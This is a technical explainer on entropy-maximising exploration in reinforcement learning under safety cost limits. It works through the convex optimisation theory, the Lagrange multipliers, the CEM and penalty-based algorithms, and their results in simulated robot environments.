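# Maximum state-entropy exploration under safety constraints

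## What is a coverage-seeking agent, and what does a safety constraint add?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Usually, the agent receives a numerical reward after every action, and training steers it towards behaviour that collects more reward. In maximum state-entropy exploration, the agent has no reward or task, and training steers it towards spreading its time as evenly as possible over all the situations in the environment. Some of those situations may be harmful, so some researchers limit the harm the agent may do while it explores.

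### States, policies and visits

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. Without the reward function, the model describes a reward-free environment, which Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) call a controlled Markov process in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*.

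A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Some policies also use the history of the run, which matters when only a single run counts. An agent following a fixed policy spends some share of its time in each state. Averaged over many runs, these shares form the policy's visit distribution d, where d(s) is the share for state s. Papers also call d the occupancy measure or state density.

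State entropy measures how even the visit distribution is:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s), summed over all states s.

The entropy is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* that an agent with no reward maximise this entropy.

In an environment with ten states, visiting each state equally often gives d(s) = 0.1 everywhere and an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the most any policy could reach. An agent that divides its time equally among only five states gets ln 5 = 1.61 nats. Visiting every state doesn't guarantee high entropy, since an agent that spends 91% of its time in one state and 1% in each of the other nine gets only 0.50 nats. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it gives the equivalent number of evenly visited states, which for this agent is e^0.50, or about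 1.6.

The formula is also the average of −ln d(s) over the agent's visits, so the agent can use −ln d(s) as its own reward for entering state s. In the last example, the reward is 4.61 for visiting one of the rare states and 0.09 for visiting the frequently visited one. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) builds on this interpretation but counts state-action pairs. With four actions in each state, this raises the maximum entropy in the ten-state example from ln 10 to ln 40 = 3.69 nats. The reward for a state changes whenever the agent's behavior changes, and this circularity is much of what makes such agents difficult to train.

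State entropy differs from randomness in the choice of actions. An agent that picks every action uniformly at random may still cover its environment very badly. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a far corner. From here on, "coverage-seeking agent" means an agent trained to maximise state entropy or a bonus that approximates it.

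### Three ways of averaging over time

The "share of its time" an agent spends in a state depends on how time is averaged, and the literature uses three averages. Suppose an agent starts in a hallway, steps into a room at the first opportunity and can never leave it. Such a room is a trap, known technically as an absorbing state. The table gives the visit distribution under each average, with a horizon of T = 10 steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

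| Average | Share of state s | Hallway | Room | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | (1/T) Σ Pr(s_t = s), over the first T steps | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.33 nats |
| Discounted | (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s), over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.33 nats |
| Long run | the finite-horizon share as T grows without bound | 0 | 1 | 0 nats |

The first two agree here because a discount factor acts like a soft horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps. Adamczyk and colleagues think this makes discounting a poor fit for exploration, since an explorer should reach states beyond any such horizon. They use the long-run average instead and assume the agent can get from every state to every other, which excludes the room without an exit.

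In *CEM*, which combines entropy maximisation with a safety limit, Yang and Spaan (2023) also avoid discounting in their problem statement, but for a reason related to harm. Energy used late in an electric vehicle's trip drains its fixed battery charge as much as energy used early. They therefore count over a finite horizon, and they suggest matching the horizon's length to the task the policy will face afterwards. Hazan and colleagues use the discounted form. For a fixed policy in a finite environment, the discounted share of time spent in each state approaches the long-run share as γ nears 1, so the choice matters most when γ is well below 1.

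### Why anyone trains for coverage

One reason to seek coverage is pretraining. A later task may give reward in only a few places, and an agent that already gets everywhere will find them sooner than an untrained one. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) tested this on a simulated two-legged walker, a four-legged machine and an arm. Each agent first practised for 2 million steps without any reward, then trained for 100,000 steps with the reward of one of twelve tasks, such as running or reaching for a target. The entropy-maximising agent adapted faster than agents pretrained on other estimates of coverage or on prediction error. An agent pretrained to learn distinct skills did better still, so the experiment supports coverage as a good way to pretrain but doesn't show that it is the best.

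The other reason to seek coverage is to collect data that can be reused across tasks. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, let agents explore without reward, added each task's rewards to the stored steps afterwards, and trained policies on the stored data alone. On four tasks for the simulated walker, policies trained on the same exploratory dataset scored on average 106% higher than policies trained on data from an agent working on just one of those tasks, standing up.

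In the same experiments, data from purely random actions worked better on the robot arm than data from any exploration method, because the exploration methods drove the arm outside its workspace, where the task gave little reward. An agent that spreads its visits evenly over all states uses some of its limited steps on useless ones.

### Reward-free exploration

A second line of work, reward-free exploration, has a related goal that people sometimes confuse with maximizing state entropy. Jin and colleagues introduced it because engineers often redesign a reward function many times before the agent behaves as they wish, and collecting new experience for each version is wasteful.

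Their scheme has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs for some number of episodes without reward and records every state, action and transition. In the planning phase, it can no longer interact with the environment. It receives a reward function, possibly chosen adversarially, and must compute from its records a policy whose value is within ε of the best achievable. Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm does this for every reward function at once. The algorithm first finds policies that reach each state worth reaching, then uses them to gather data, estimates the transition table from the data, and plans on that table as if it were the true one.

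Reward-free exploration therefore aims at accurate later plans, and evenness matters only as a means to that. It differs from maximising state entropy in at least two ways. First, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues ignores a state that even the best-aimed policy reaches only, say, once in a million runs, because such a state can hardly affect the value of any plan. State entropy has no such cut-off. Second, reward-free exploration ends, because after enough records of what each action does in a state, further visits add almost nothing. A policy that maximises state entropy keeps circulating through every state for as long as it runs. It follows from the definitions that a reward-free explorer needs only some visits to a dangerous state, while an entropy maximiser needs to spend a steady share of its time there.

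Jin and colleagues showed that an agent with exactly maximal entropy would gather data about as useful as their own method's. Real algorithms only get close to the maximum, and by their estimate, getting close enough takes a number of episodes that grows with the fifth power of the number of states, compared with the square for their method. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* that getting near maximal entropy is easier than reward-free exploration. For high accuracy, their episode count grows in proportion to the number of states, while reward-free exploration cannot do better than the square. An agent can therefore visit states almost evenly long before it knows enough to plan for any reward.

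### Costs and limits

A constrained Markov decision process adds two things to the model: a cost, which is a number attached to each state or action that marks harm, and a cost limit, the most of it that a policy may incur. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the general form, with several kinds of cost and a separate limit for each. In the version that Yang and Spaan study, a policy is safe if its total cost over the horizon, averaged over runs, stays within the limit. This is the expected-cost constraint, and the agent's problem becomes:

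maximise H(d), subject to: expected total cost over T steps ≤ cost limit.

For the electric vehicle, the cost of an action is the energy it uses, and the limit is the battery's capacity. For a robot in a room with a hazard zone, each step inside the zone can have a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0, so the limit is the maximum number of steps the robot may spend in the zone.

When each state has a cost, the expected total cost of a run is T times the sum over states of d(s) times the cost of s, so a cost limit constrains the visit distribution. For example, if each step in a hazard state costs 1, a limit of 10 over a 200-step run lets the agent spend at most 5% of its time in hazards on average. If two of the ten states in the earlier example are hazards, an agent that visits all states equally spends 20% of its time in them, or 40 steps per run, which is four times the limit. The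 expected cost is a weighted sum of the visit shares, so adding the limit keeps the problem convex, and much of the theory depends on this.

Yang and Spaan argue for constraining harm rather than subtracting it from the agent's score. A constraint keeps safety separate from the goal, so nobody has to design one signal that trades them off well. The argument is especially strong here because the score is in nats, and someone would have to decide in advance how many nats of coverage would offset damage to a robot. A limit in steps or kilowatt-hours is easier to choose. Constraints also have uses beyond safety. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) uses them for resource budgets and to keep an explorer's behaviour close to an expert's.

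A constraint on the average still allows bad runs. If nineteen runs in twenty avoid the hazard zone and the twentieth spends all 200 steps in it, the policy exactly meets the limit of 10. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions a stricter constraint, conditional value at risk, which averages only over the worst fraction of cases.

### Where the danger signal comes from

Coverage training needs a safety constraint because state entropy depends only on d(s), the share of time the agent spends in each state s, regardless of whether the state is harmful. Swapping the labels of a safe corner and an open stairwell leaves the entropy unchanged. Avoiding the stairwell also raises the reward for returning to it. If an agent cuts its visits there to 0.1% of its time, the reward −ln d(s) rises to 6.91, three times the 2.30 for each of ten states visited equally.

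Yang and Spaan trained MEPOL, an established entropy-maximising algorithm that does not account for cost, in environments with forbidden regions, including a plane with a hazard in the middle and a hilly track on which the car must not go too far left. MEPOL explored all of them very well but exceeded the cost limit. Maps of its visits in the simpler environments showed that the agent covered the unsafe areas along with the rest.

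Something similar happens when training rewards diverse skills rather than even visits to states. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated cheetah robot that learned to roll in all directions because rolling added variety, although its designers wanted it to run. To correct this, they used a large pretrained model to score each state by how well it fits human intentions, and weighted the training signal by that score. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), which uses a physical robot that a fall can damage, the user writes the cost function and defines the set of safe states by hand. Yang and Spaan's agents receive their costs from the simulator. The judgement of what is dangerous comes from a different source each time but never from the coverage objective, which rewards visiting a dangerous state like any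 other unless someone marks the danger.

Two questions are therefore open for any such agent. The first is how a cost limit changes where the agent goes and how much it reduces coverage. The second is whether the limit is enough to keep the agent from getting trapped, taking irreversible steps, or reaching states that give it much more power over its environment than intended.

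## How does a cost limit reshape the visits of an entropy-maximising agent?

A cost limit moves an entropy-maximising agent's visits away from hazards. Unless the limit is zero, the best policy still visits every hazard it can reach, and when the limit binds, the policy's cost equals the limit. Both results follow from the shape of the entropy function, and the proofs are short when they use visit distributions instead of policies.

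### Averaging policies and averaging visits

Entropy is a concave function of the visit distribution, meaning that the average of two distributions has at least the average of their entropies. On a convex set (a set that contains every average of its members), any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so a search that keeps increasing entropy can't get stuck at a second-best answer.

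Hazan and colleagues showed that entropy is not concave in the policy. Their counterexample has six states in a triangle, with one at the top, two in the middle row and three at the bottom. The agent starts at the top, moves down to the left or right twice, then stays where it lands. With a discount factor near 1, it spends nearly all its time in the bottom row, so its entropy depends on how evenly the policy spreads it across those three states. The table gives probabilities that fit this construction, and "outward" in the table means towards the nearer bottom corner.

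| Policy | Left at the top | Outward from the left state | Outward from the right state | Bottom-row shares | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| Average of A's and B's action probabilities | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 1.082 |
| Policy that matches a coin toss between A and B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |

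Averaging the action probabilities of A and B gives a worse policy than either. If the agent instead tosses a coin before each run and follows A or B throughout, the two visit distributions average, and the result stays even. A memoryless policy can do the same without the coin, because it is a standard result that such a policy can reproduce the visit distribution of any other, including one that tosses coins or remembers the run so far. It takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a)/d(s), where d(s,a) is the share of time the original policy spends in s taking a, and d(s) is its total share of time in s. In the example, this gives a probability of 2/3 for going outward. Policy A always goes outward from the left state but gets there half as often as B, so it has half the weight there.

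A set of shares d(s,a) belongs to some policy exactly when the time flowing into each state matches the time the agent spends there. In discounted form, with d₀ for the starting distribution and P for the transition probabilities, this reads:

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′,a′) d(s′,a′), for every state s.

These equations are linear, so together with the requirement that no share be negative, they define a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the polytope consists of the visit distributions of the deterministic policies and all their weighted averages. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) gives the long-run version of the equations, where γ is 1 and there is no starting term. The set of attainable distributions is also convex over a finite horizon, provided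 the policy may depend on the step number.

A cost limit adds one linear constraint, so the part of the polytope that satisfies it is still convex. For a small environment with known transitions, finding the best policy within the limit is therefore an ordinary convex optimisation problem. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term "hidden convexity" for problems that become convex after such a change of variables. Entropy is strictly concave in the state shares, so the best state shares are unique, although several policies may produce them.

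### The price of cost

Let k be the cost limit divided by the number of steps, so that k = 0.05 allows the agent 5% of its time in states of cost 1. The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L(d, λ) = H(d) − λ (Σ d(s) c(s) − k), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the rate at which the maximum achievable entropy rises as the cost limit increases. At the solution, either λ is zero or the agent's cost equals the limit. Yang and Spaan's algorithm searches for λ during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise.

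Differentiating the Lagrangian gives each state a value, up to a constant that is the same everywhere:

r(s) = −ln d(s) − λ c(s).

A distribution is optimal when no other attainable distribution collects more of this r on average. The best policy must therefore be optimal for the reward computed from its own visits. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves a general form of this condition, with any convex function in place of negative entropy and any number of cost limits.

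Now suppose the agent can produce every distribution. It could then shift time from any state to any other, so at the optimum r(s) must be equal everywhere. This gives

d(s) = exp(−λ c(s)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators. States of equal cost get equal time, and each extra unit of cost divides a state's share by e^λ.

In the ten-state environment with two hazards of cost 1 and a limit of 5%, the agent spends 2.5% of its time in each hazard and 95%/8 = 11.875% in each safe state. The Lagrange multiplier on the cost limit is the logarithm of the ratio of safe-state time to hazard time, ln 4.75 = 1.56. The next table gives the results for different limits, along with the equivalent number of evenly visited states.

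| Limit on hazard time | Hazard steps in a 200-step run | Each hazard | Each safe state | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent states | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 2.079 | 8.00 | no finite value |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.05% | 12.49% | 2.086 | 8.05 | 5.52 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.5% | 12.375% | 2.122 | 8.34 | 3.21 |
| 5% | 10 | 2.5% | 11.875% | 2.209 | 9.10 | 1.56 |
| 20% or more | 40 | 10% | 10% | 2.303 | 10.00 | 0 |

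Most of the entropy gain comes from the early part of the allowance. Going from a ban to a 5% limit recovers 58% of the entropy that the ban loses, with a quarter of the hazard time that an unconstrained agent would spend. The marginal gain falls as the allowance grows, so its value at the 5% limit, 1.56 nats per unit of allowance, overstates the gain from a sizeable increase. Raising the limit from 5% to 6% adds 0.0146 nats, not the 0.0156 that this rate implies.

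When hazards differ in severity, the exponential form makes visits fall steeply as cost rises. If one hazard costs 1 per step and the other costs 5, again with k = 0.05, the Lagrange multiplier drops to 0.97, and the agent spends 4.5% of its time in the mild hazard and 0.09% in the severe one. Over 200-step runs, that is about one step in the severe hazard every five runs.

In this environment, replacing the limit with a penalty of 1.56 nats per unit of hazard time would produce identical visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general result for strictly convex regularisers: if some policy costs less than the limit, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the right penalty subtracted. The result carries over to state entropy when the costs depend only on states. But the right penalty depends on the environment. If five of the ten states turn out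 to be hazards, a fixed penalty of 1.56 lets the agent spend 17% of its time in them, whereas a 5% limit still holds that time to 5%.

### When the agent can't go everywhere directly

In most environments, an agent can't produce every distribution of visits, so it may not be able to reach the exponential one. The entropy minus λ times the expected cost equals, up to a constant, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's visits and the distribution exp(−λ c(s))/Z. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. For a given λ, the agent therefore gets as close to the exponential distribution as its environment allows. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) also has the agent match a target distribution p*(s), which a designer picks, and gives it a reward of ln p*(s) − ln d(s) for each visit. Setting p*(s)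 to the exponential distribution recovers r(s), up to a constant.

A cost limit can shift more visits away from the safe states behind a hazard than from the hazard itself. Suppose eight safe states form two groups of four, connected only through a single hazard state of cost 1. The agent starts each 200-step run in the first group, moves freely within a group, and may spend at most 0.1 steps per run in the hazard on average. Its best plan is to cross at once in one run out of ten and stay on the far side. Each far state then gets about 2.5% of the time and each near state about 22.5%.

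In this toy example, loosening the limit slightly raises the achievable entropy at a rate of about 2.2 nats per extra hazard step per run. In the open ten-state environment with the same limit, the rate is 0.03. The value of entering a hazard thus depends heavily on the map, and a designer who sets a limit based only on the harm in a state won't know how strongly the objective rewards entering it.

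### Why no fixed reward replaces the objective

In the ten-state example with the 5% limit, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on r(s) as a fixed reward would have no reason to spread its visits, because all ten states have the same reward. Each safe state has a reward of −ln 0.11875 = 2.13. Each hazard has −ln 0.025 = 3.69 minus the penalty of 1.56, which is also 2.13. The agent could stay in one state for the whole run, even if that state were a hazard.

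Rewards can lead an agent to maximise state entropy only if they keep changing with its visits. Yang and Spaan remarked that it isn't clear how to design an ordinary reward for state entropy, and Zahavy and colleagues proved that it is impossible in general. Any fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state, but there may be no deterministic policy that maximises entropy.

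Maximising state entropy can require a random policy even without a cost limit. If an agent must move at every step between a hub and two rooms connected only to the hub, a deterministic policy alternates between the hub and one room forever, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. Picking a room at random each time gives 1.04. A cost limit can create the same need for randomness where there was none. In a ten-state environment where the agent can move from any state to any other, a deterministic tour of all ten spends equal time in each, which maximises entropy when there is no limit. With a limit, the best split may be 2.5% of the time in each hazard and 11.875% in each safe state. No deterministic policy can achieve that split, because each one ends up in a cycle that gives equal time to every state on it.

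Zahavy and colleagues get around this by computing a new reward from the visits so far after each round of training, and they prove that the average of the resulting policies approaches the optimum. Hazan and colleagues had already used this method for entropy, and several algorithms for larger problems are based on it.

### The value of a first visit

The price column in the ten-state table rises as the limit tightens, and it has no ceiling. The reason is that −x ln x, the contribution of a state with share x, has infinite slope at x = 0. The consequence holds for any environment with finitely many states, provided some policy costs strictly less than the limit: **the best policy within the limit visits every state the agent can reach.**

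To prove it, suppose the best distribution d* gave no time to some reachable state h.

1. Some attainable distribution e visits h, and some attainable distribution b costs less than the limit. Mix b with a little of e, so little that the mixture f still meets the limit. Then f gives h some share q > 0.
2. Let the agent follow the policy for f in a fraction ε of its runs and the policy for d* in the rest. Its visits average to (1−ε)d* + εf, which meets the limit because both parts do.
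3. State h now has share εq and contributes εq ln(1/(εq)) to the entropy. Any other state that d* left unvisited can only add to it.
4. For the states that d* already visited, −x ln x has a finite slope, so for small ε the loss there is at most Kε, for some constant K.
5. The net gain is at least ε [q ln(1/(εq)) − K]. As ε shrinks, the logarithm grows without bound while K stays the same, so for small enough ε the gain is positive. Then d* was not the best distribution after all.

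Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have a general theorem of this kind for convex regularisers whose slope becomes infinite at the edge of the attainable set.

Step 2 relies on averaging over runs, so a hazard can average a hundredth of a visit per run. When entropy is calculated only from the visits within one run, a first visit has a finite value.

The entropy gain can be small even when the slope is infinite. In the ten-state example, the slope is 12.4 at a limit of one hazard step in a million, but using that limit adds only about 0.00001 nats. A training algorithm with noisy entropy estimates wouldn't detect such a small gain. The theorem describes the optimum, and a real agent may miss such rare visits or make too many of them.

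Algorithms also tend to cap the slope. Hazan and colleagues' convergence proof needs a finite slope, so they replace ln d(s) with ln(d(s) + σ), where σ is a small constant. For ten states and a target accuracy of 0.1 nats, their recipe gives σ = 0.0005, which limits the value of a first visit to 7.6 nats. At any price above about 6.5, an agent with this smoothed objective would never visit the two hazards.

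The measure of coverage matters too. The sum of squared shares is another reasonable measure of evenness, but its slope at zero is finite. In the example with a mild and a severe hazard, an agent minimising this sum would therefore use its whole cost allowance in the mild hazard and never enter the severe one, whereas the entropy maximiser enters the severe one every few runs.

Some coverage objectives reward visits to rare state-action pairs more strongly than entropy does. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) studies a family of these objectives in which the value of one more visit grows at least as fast as 1/d as a pair's visitation frequency d approaches zero, compared with ln(1/d) for entropy. The mildest member is a weighted sum of ln d over state-action pairs. This sum equals minus infinity if the agent never tries some pair. If a constraint banned any pair,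 every permitted policy would therefore score minus infinity, and the objective could not rank them unless the designer also dropped that pair from the sum.

### Spending the allowance

If the cost limit binds, meaning that the unconstrained optimum breaks it, every optimal policy uses the full cost budget, even though an agent could visit every hazard and stay well below the limit. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved this for ordinary rewards in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using another mixture argument that carries over to entropy. If a policy stays below the limit, the agent can follow the unconstrained optimum in a small fraction of its runs without exceeding the limit. By concavity, this raises the entropy, so the original policy was not optimal.

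Fan and colleagues built a training method on this. When the policy's cost is below the limit, the method deliberately raises it towards the limit. This makes sense if the designer accepts the level of harm that the limit marks, but it is a bad idea if the designer chose the limit as an outer bound and hoped the agent would stay well inside it.

Experiments show the same tendency. Wolf and colleagues trained an entropy-maximising agent on a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright while staying near the middle of its track. As the entropy rose during training, the cost climbed towards the safety threshold.

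A limit that doesn't bind has no effect. In the ten-state example, an agent allowed to spend up to 30% of its time in the hazards spends 20% there, as it would without a limit, and the Lagrange multiplier is zero.

When the limit is exactly zero and costs can't be negative, no policy costs less than the limit, so the proof about first visits fails at its first step. The agent never visits the hazards, and the entropy is ln 8. No finite multiplier λ produces this result, because exp(−λ) is positive for every finite λ. An algorithm that adjusts λ during training would, with exact entropy, keep raising it while the hazard visits shrank towards zero without reaching it. If the actions that lead to the hazards are known, removing them is a better way to enforce a strict ban.

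### Closeness to a reference policy

The argument for convexity does not require the limit to be on a cost. Zahavy and colleagues extend their method to any convex constraint on the visit distribution, with a Lagrange multiplier for each. Wolf and colleagues use this to keep an exploring agent close to an expert. Their agent maximises entropy while the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its visits from those of a reference policy stays below a set limit. In a simulated task where the reference policy always headed for the centre of an arena, raising this limit made coverage more even.

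If every distribution is attainable and the price of this constraint is ν, the same calculation as before gives

d(s) ∝ d_ref(s)^(ν/(1+ν)).

The exponent lies between 0 and 1, so the agent's visits follow a flatter version of the reference distribution. They become flatter still as the budget grows and the constraint's Lagrange multiplier falls.

Unlike a cost limit, this constraint rules out every state that the reference policy never visits, because visiting such a state, however rarely, makes the divergence infinite, which exceeds any finite budget. If the reference policy comes from an expert who never enters the stairwell, the explorer cannot enter it either, even if no one has labelled it dangerous. The same applies to harmless places the expert happened not to visit.

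The protection fails for a hazard that the expert enters rarely. Suppose the expert spends 0.1% of its time in each of the two hazards and divides the rest evenly over the eight safe states. With ν = 1, the explorer takes the square root of each share and rescales, which gives each hazard 1.1%. Its total hazard time is eleven times the expert's, yet the divergence is only 0.033 nats. A small divergence budget can therefore allow a large relative increase in the rarest behaviour. To limit harm, the designer can add a cost limit to the same problem, and the feasible set stays convex because both constraints are convex.

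## Which algorithms find such policies, and what did they do in experiments?

The convex approach needs a small environment with known transitions. A simulated robot car has dozens of continuous state variables, and the agent doesn't know its transition probabilities, so an algorithm has to improve a neural-network policy from sampled runs. The most direct attempts are CEM, by Yang and Spaan, and the Policy Gradient Penalty method, by Wolf and colleagues. The two methods differ mainly in how they enforce the safety limit and in what their inventors proved about the final policy.

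### How CEM works

In a continuous environment, an agent almost never visits the same state twice, so visit counts don't help estimate entropy. CEM instead takes a batch of N visited states and measures the distance from each one to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. A ball of that radius around the state holds about k of the N samples, so the density of visits there is roughly k/N divided by the ball's volume. The entropy estimate is the average of −ln(density) over the batch, plus a small correction.

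For example, with 1,000 samples on a plane and k = 4, a state whose fourth-nearest neighbour is 0.05 away has an estimated density of about 0.51 and contributes 0.67 nats. If the neighbour is 0.2 away, the state contributes 3.45 nats. Entropy defined this way depends on the units of measurement and can be negative, so we can use it to rank methods within one environment but not to compare environments.

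Each round of training has four steps.

1. The agent follows its current policy for a batch of complete runs of T steps, recording states, actions and costs.
2. CEM averages the total cost of the runs and subtracts the limit. It adds a multiple of the difference to the safety weight ω, which never drops below zero. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, or price of cost.
3. It adjusts the policy to raise the estimated entropy minus ω times the expected cost. It reuses the same batch, weighting each state by how much likelier the new policy is to produce it than the old one.
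4. It stops when the new visit distribution has moved a set Kullback–Leibler divergence away from the old one. This boundary is called a trust region, and beyond it the reweighted samples are a poor guide to the new policy. CEM then discards the batch and starts again.

With a cost limit of 10, a measured cost of 40 and a step size of 0.01, the safety weight rises by 0.3 in one round. If the next batch has a measured cost of 5, the weight falls by 0.05.

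Step 3 uses a discounted cost, although the limit is on the undiscounted total. Gradients computed from the total cost of long runs are noisy, so CEM takes the discounted cost expected from each visited state onwards and averages it over the batch. When runs are much longer than 1/(1−γ) steps, this average is close to the cost per step divided by 1−γ. The total is the cost per step times T, so the two are roughly proportional. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, a total of 10 corresponds to a discounted value of 1. An error in this approximation can distort a policy update, but CEM still detects when the limit is exceeded because ω depends on the undiscounted total.

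### What the convergence result assumes

Yang and Spaan argue that the safety weight ω settles near an optimal value, using a theorem that Qin, Chen and Fan proved in 2021 for reinforcement learning with limits on state density. If each policy update comes within ε of the best score for the current weight, and the weight changes in small enough steps, then ω ends up within a distance proportional to √(ε/μ) of an optimal value, where μ measures how sharply the objective curves as a function of the visit distribution.

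The argument holds only if costs depend on states, not actions, and μ is greater than zero. With finitely many states, μ is always greater than zero because the second derivative of x ln x is 1/x, which is at least 1 for any share x. In a continuous environment, the density of visits can become so high that the curvature approaches zero, and Yang and Spaan suggest adding a regularising term in that case.

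The more demanding assumption concerns ε. Entropy isn't concave in the policy, so a neural network may get stuck at a local optimum, and it is hard to measure how far an update fell short. The theorem therefore shows that imperfect updates needn't destabilize the safety weight, but it doesn't quantify the final policy's cost. Wolf and colleagues classify CEM as a heuristic with no guarantee of global convergence, even in small finite environments.

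### CEM in five environments

Yang and Spaan tested CEM in simulation with ten random seeds per environment. They used the plane with a central hazard, the hilly track, a cart that must balance a pole while staying in a certain region, and two robot tasks. In PointGoal (36 state variables), a robot moves among hazards and a vase. In CarButton (56 state variables), a car must avoid fixed hazards, moving obstacles and the wrong button. Every unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0.

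The experiments compared CEM with three other methods. MEPOL explored widely but exceeded the cost limit. The other two used SAC-λ, which makes the agent's actions as random as possible while a Lagrange multiplier enforces the cost limit. One version had no reward, and the other added a bonus for states far from their neighbours. Both ended up within the limit. Their state entropy improved a good deal on the hilly track and the cart, but they explored poorly on the plane and in the two robot tasks. Only CEM explored widely with a cost within the limit.

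This is decent evidence that a cost limit and high coverage are compatible in such environments. It is weaker evidence for CEM's design, because neither of the safe baselines maximises state entropy directly. Their failure mostly confirms that random actions are a bad substitute for maximising coverage. MEPOL with a fixed penalty for each unsafe step would have been a fairer baseline.

The safety limit applies to CEM's final policy, and during training the agent learns where the hazards are partly by running into them. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes CEM, describes the training environment as a controlled one that allows unsafe interactions.

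### Passing the caution on to a new task

Yang and Spaan tested whether a safe explorer can make later learning safer. They used SaGui, a framework that Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023). In SaGui, an explorer trained without reward becomes the guide, and a new policy, the student, learns the task. The student gets a bonus for acting like the guide, and the bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer. The student controls each run until the first unsafe interaction, and then the guide takes over until the run ends.

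SaGui includes a theorem showing that a guide that is safe in the practice environment is also safe in the real one if the available actions are the same, the real cost limit is no tighter, and the practice environment preserves the expected cost of every action. The theorem does not apply if the hazards change.

Yang and Spaan compared three guides on PointGoal and CarButton, along with a student that had no guide:

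| Guide | Trained with | Student's reward | Student's cost during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-exploring | MEPOL | High quickly | No clear improvement over no guide |
| Over-cautious | SAC-λ without reward | Worse than with no guide | Within the limit |
| Balanced | CEM | High quickly | Within the limit |

The over-cautious guide kept its student safe but prevented it from finding the goal. The comparison with the over-exploring guide is harder to interpret because Yang and Spaan did not let that guide take over from its student, reasoning that an unsafe policy can't bring the student back to safety. Some of that student's extra safety cost may therefore come from the lack of takeovers. In SaGui's own tests, students that collected all their data without the guide exceeded the safety limit early in training.

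Whether the takeover helps also depends on the kind of harm. If touching a hazard adds 1 to the total cost and the run continues, a guide that takes over afterwards can keep the total low. But if the first unsafe step is a fall down a stairwell, the guide takes over too late to prevent it.

### Why an average over training is not enough

CEM's safety weight rises as long as the policy is over the cost limit, so it may be too high by the time the cost has come down. The policy then becomes too cautious, the weight falls, and the cost climbs back over the limit. A 2025 method by Ying and colleagues also adjusts the policy and the safety weight in turn, an approach known as primal-dual. They proved that the entropy gets close to the best possible and the cost stays close to the limit, on average over all the policies produced during training.

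Such an average can hide large violations. Suppose the limit is 10 hazard steps per run, and the policies produced during training alternate between 0 and 20. They average 10 steps, so the average violation is zero. But stopping training at an arbitrary moment and deploying the latest policy gives an even chance of 20 hazard steps per run.

In principle, one could deploy the average by picking one of the stored policies at random before each run. But this requires storing every network, and half the runs would still follow the policy with twice the allowed cost. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't help either, because the resulting network may not behave like any of the originals.

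### The Policy Gradient Penalty method

Wolf and colleagues set out to prove something about the last policy. Their method has no multiplier. It maximises

H(d) − β · max(0, C(d) − k)²,

where C(d) is the policy's average cost, k is the limit and β is a fixed penalty strength. A policy within the limit pays nothing, and the penalty for exceeding it grows with the square of the excess. Here H(d) is the entropy over state-action pairs.

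Like the earlier methods for maximising entropy, this one computes a new reward in each round. For any smooth function of the visit distribution, the gradient with respect to the policy equals the gradient for an ordinary reward, which one gets by differentiating the function. Wolf and colleagues call this a pseudo-reward. For the penalised objective it is, up to a constant,

r(s,a) = −ln d(s,a) − 2β · max(0, C(d) − k) · c(s,a).

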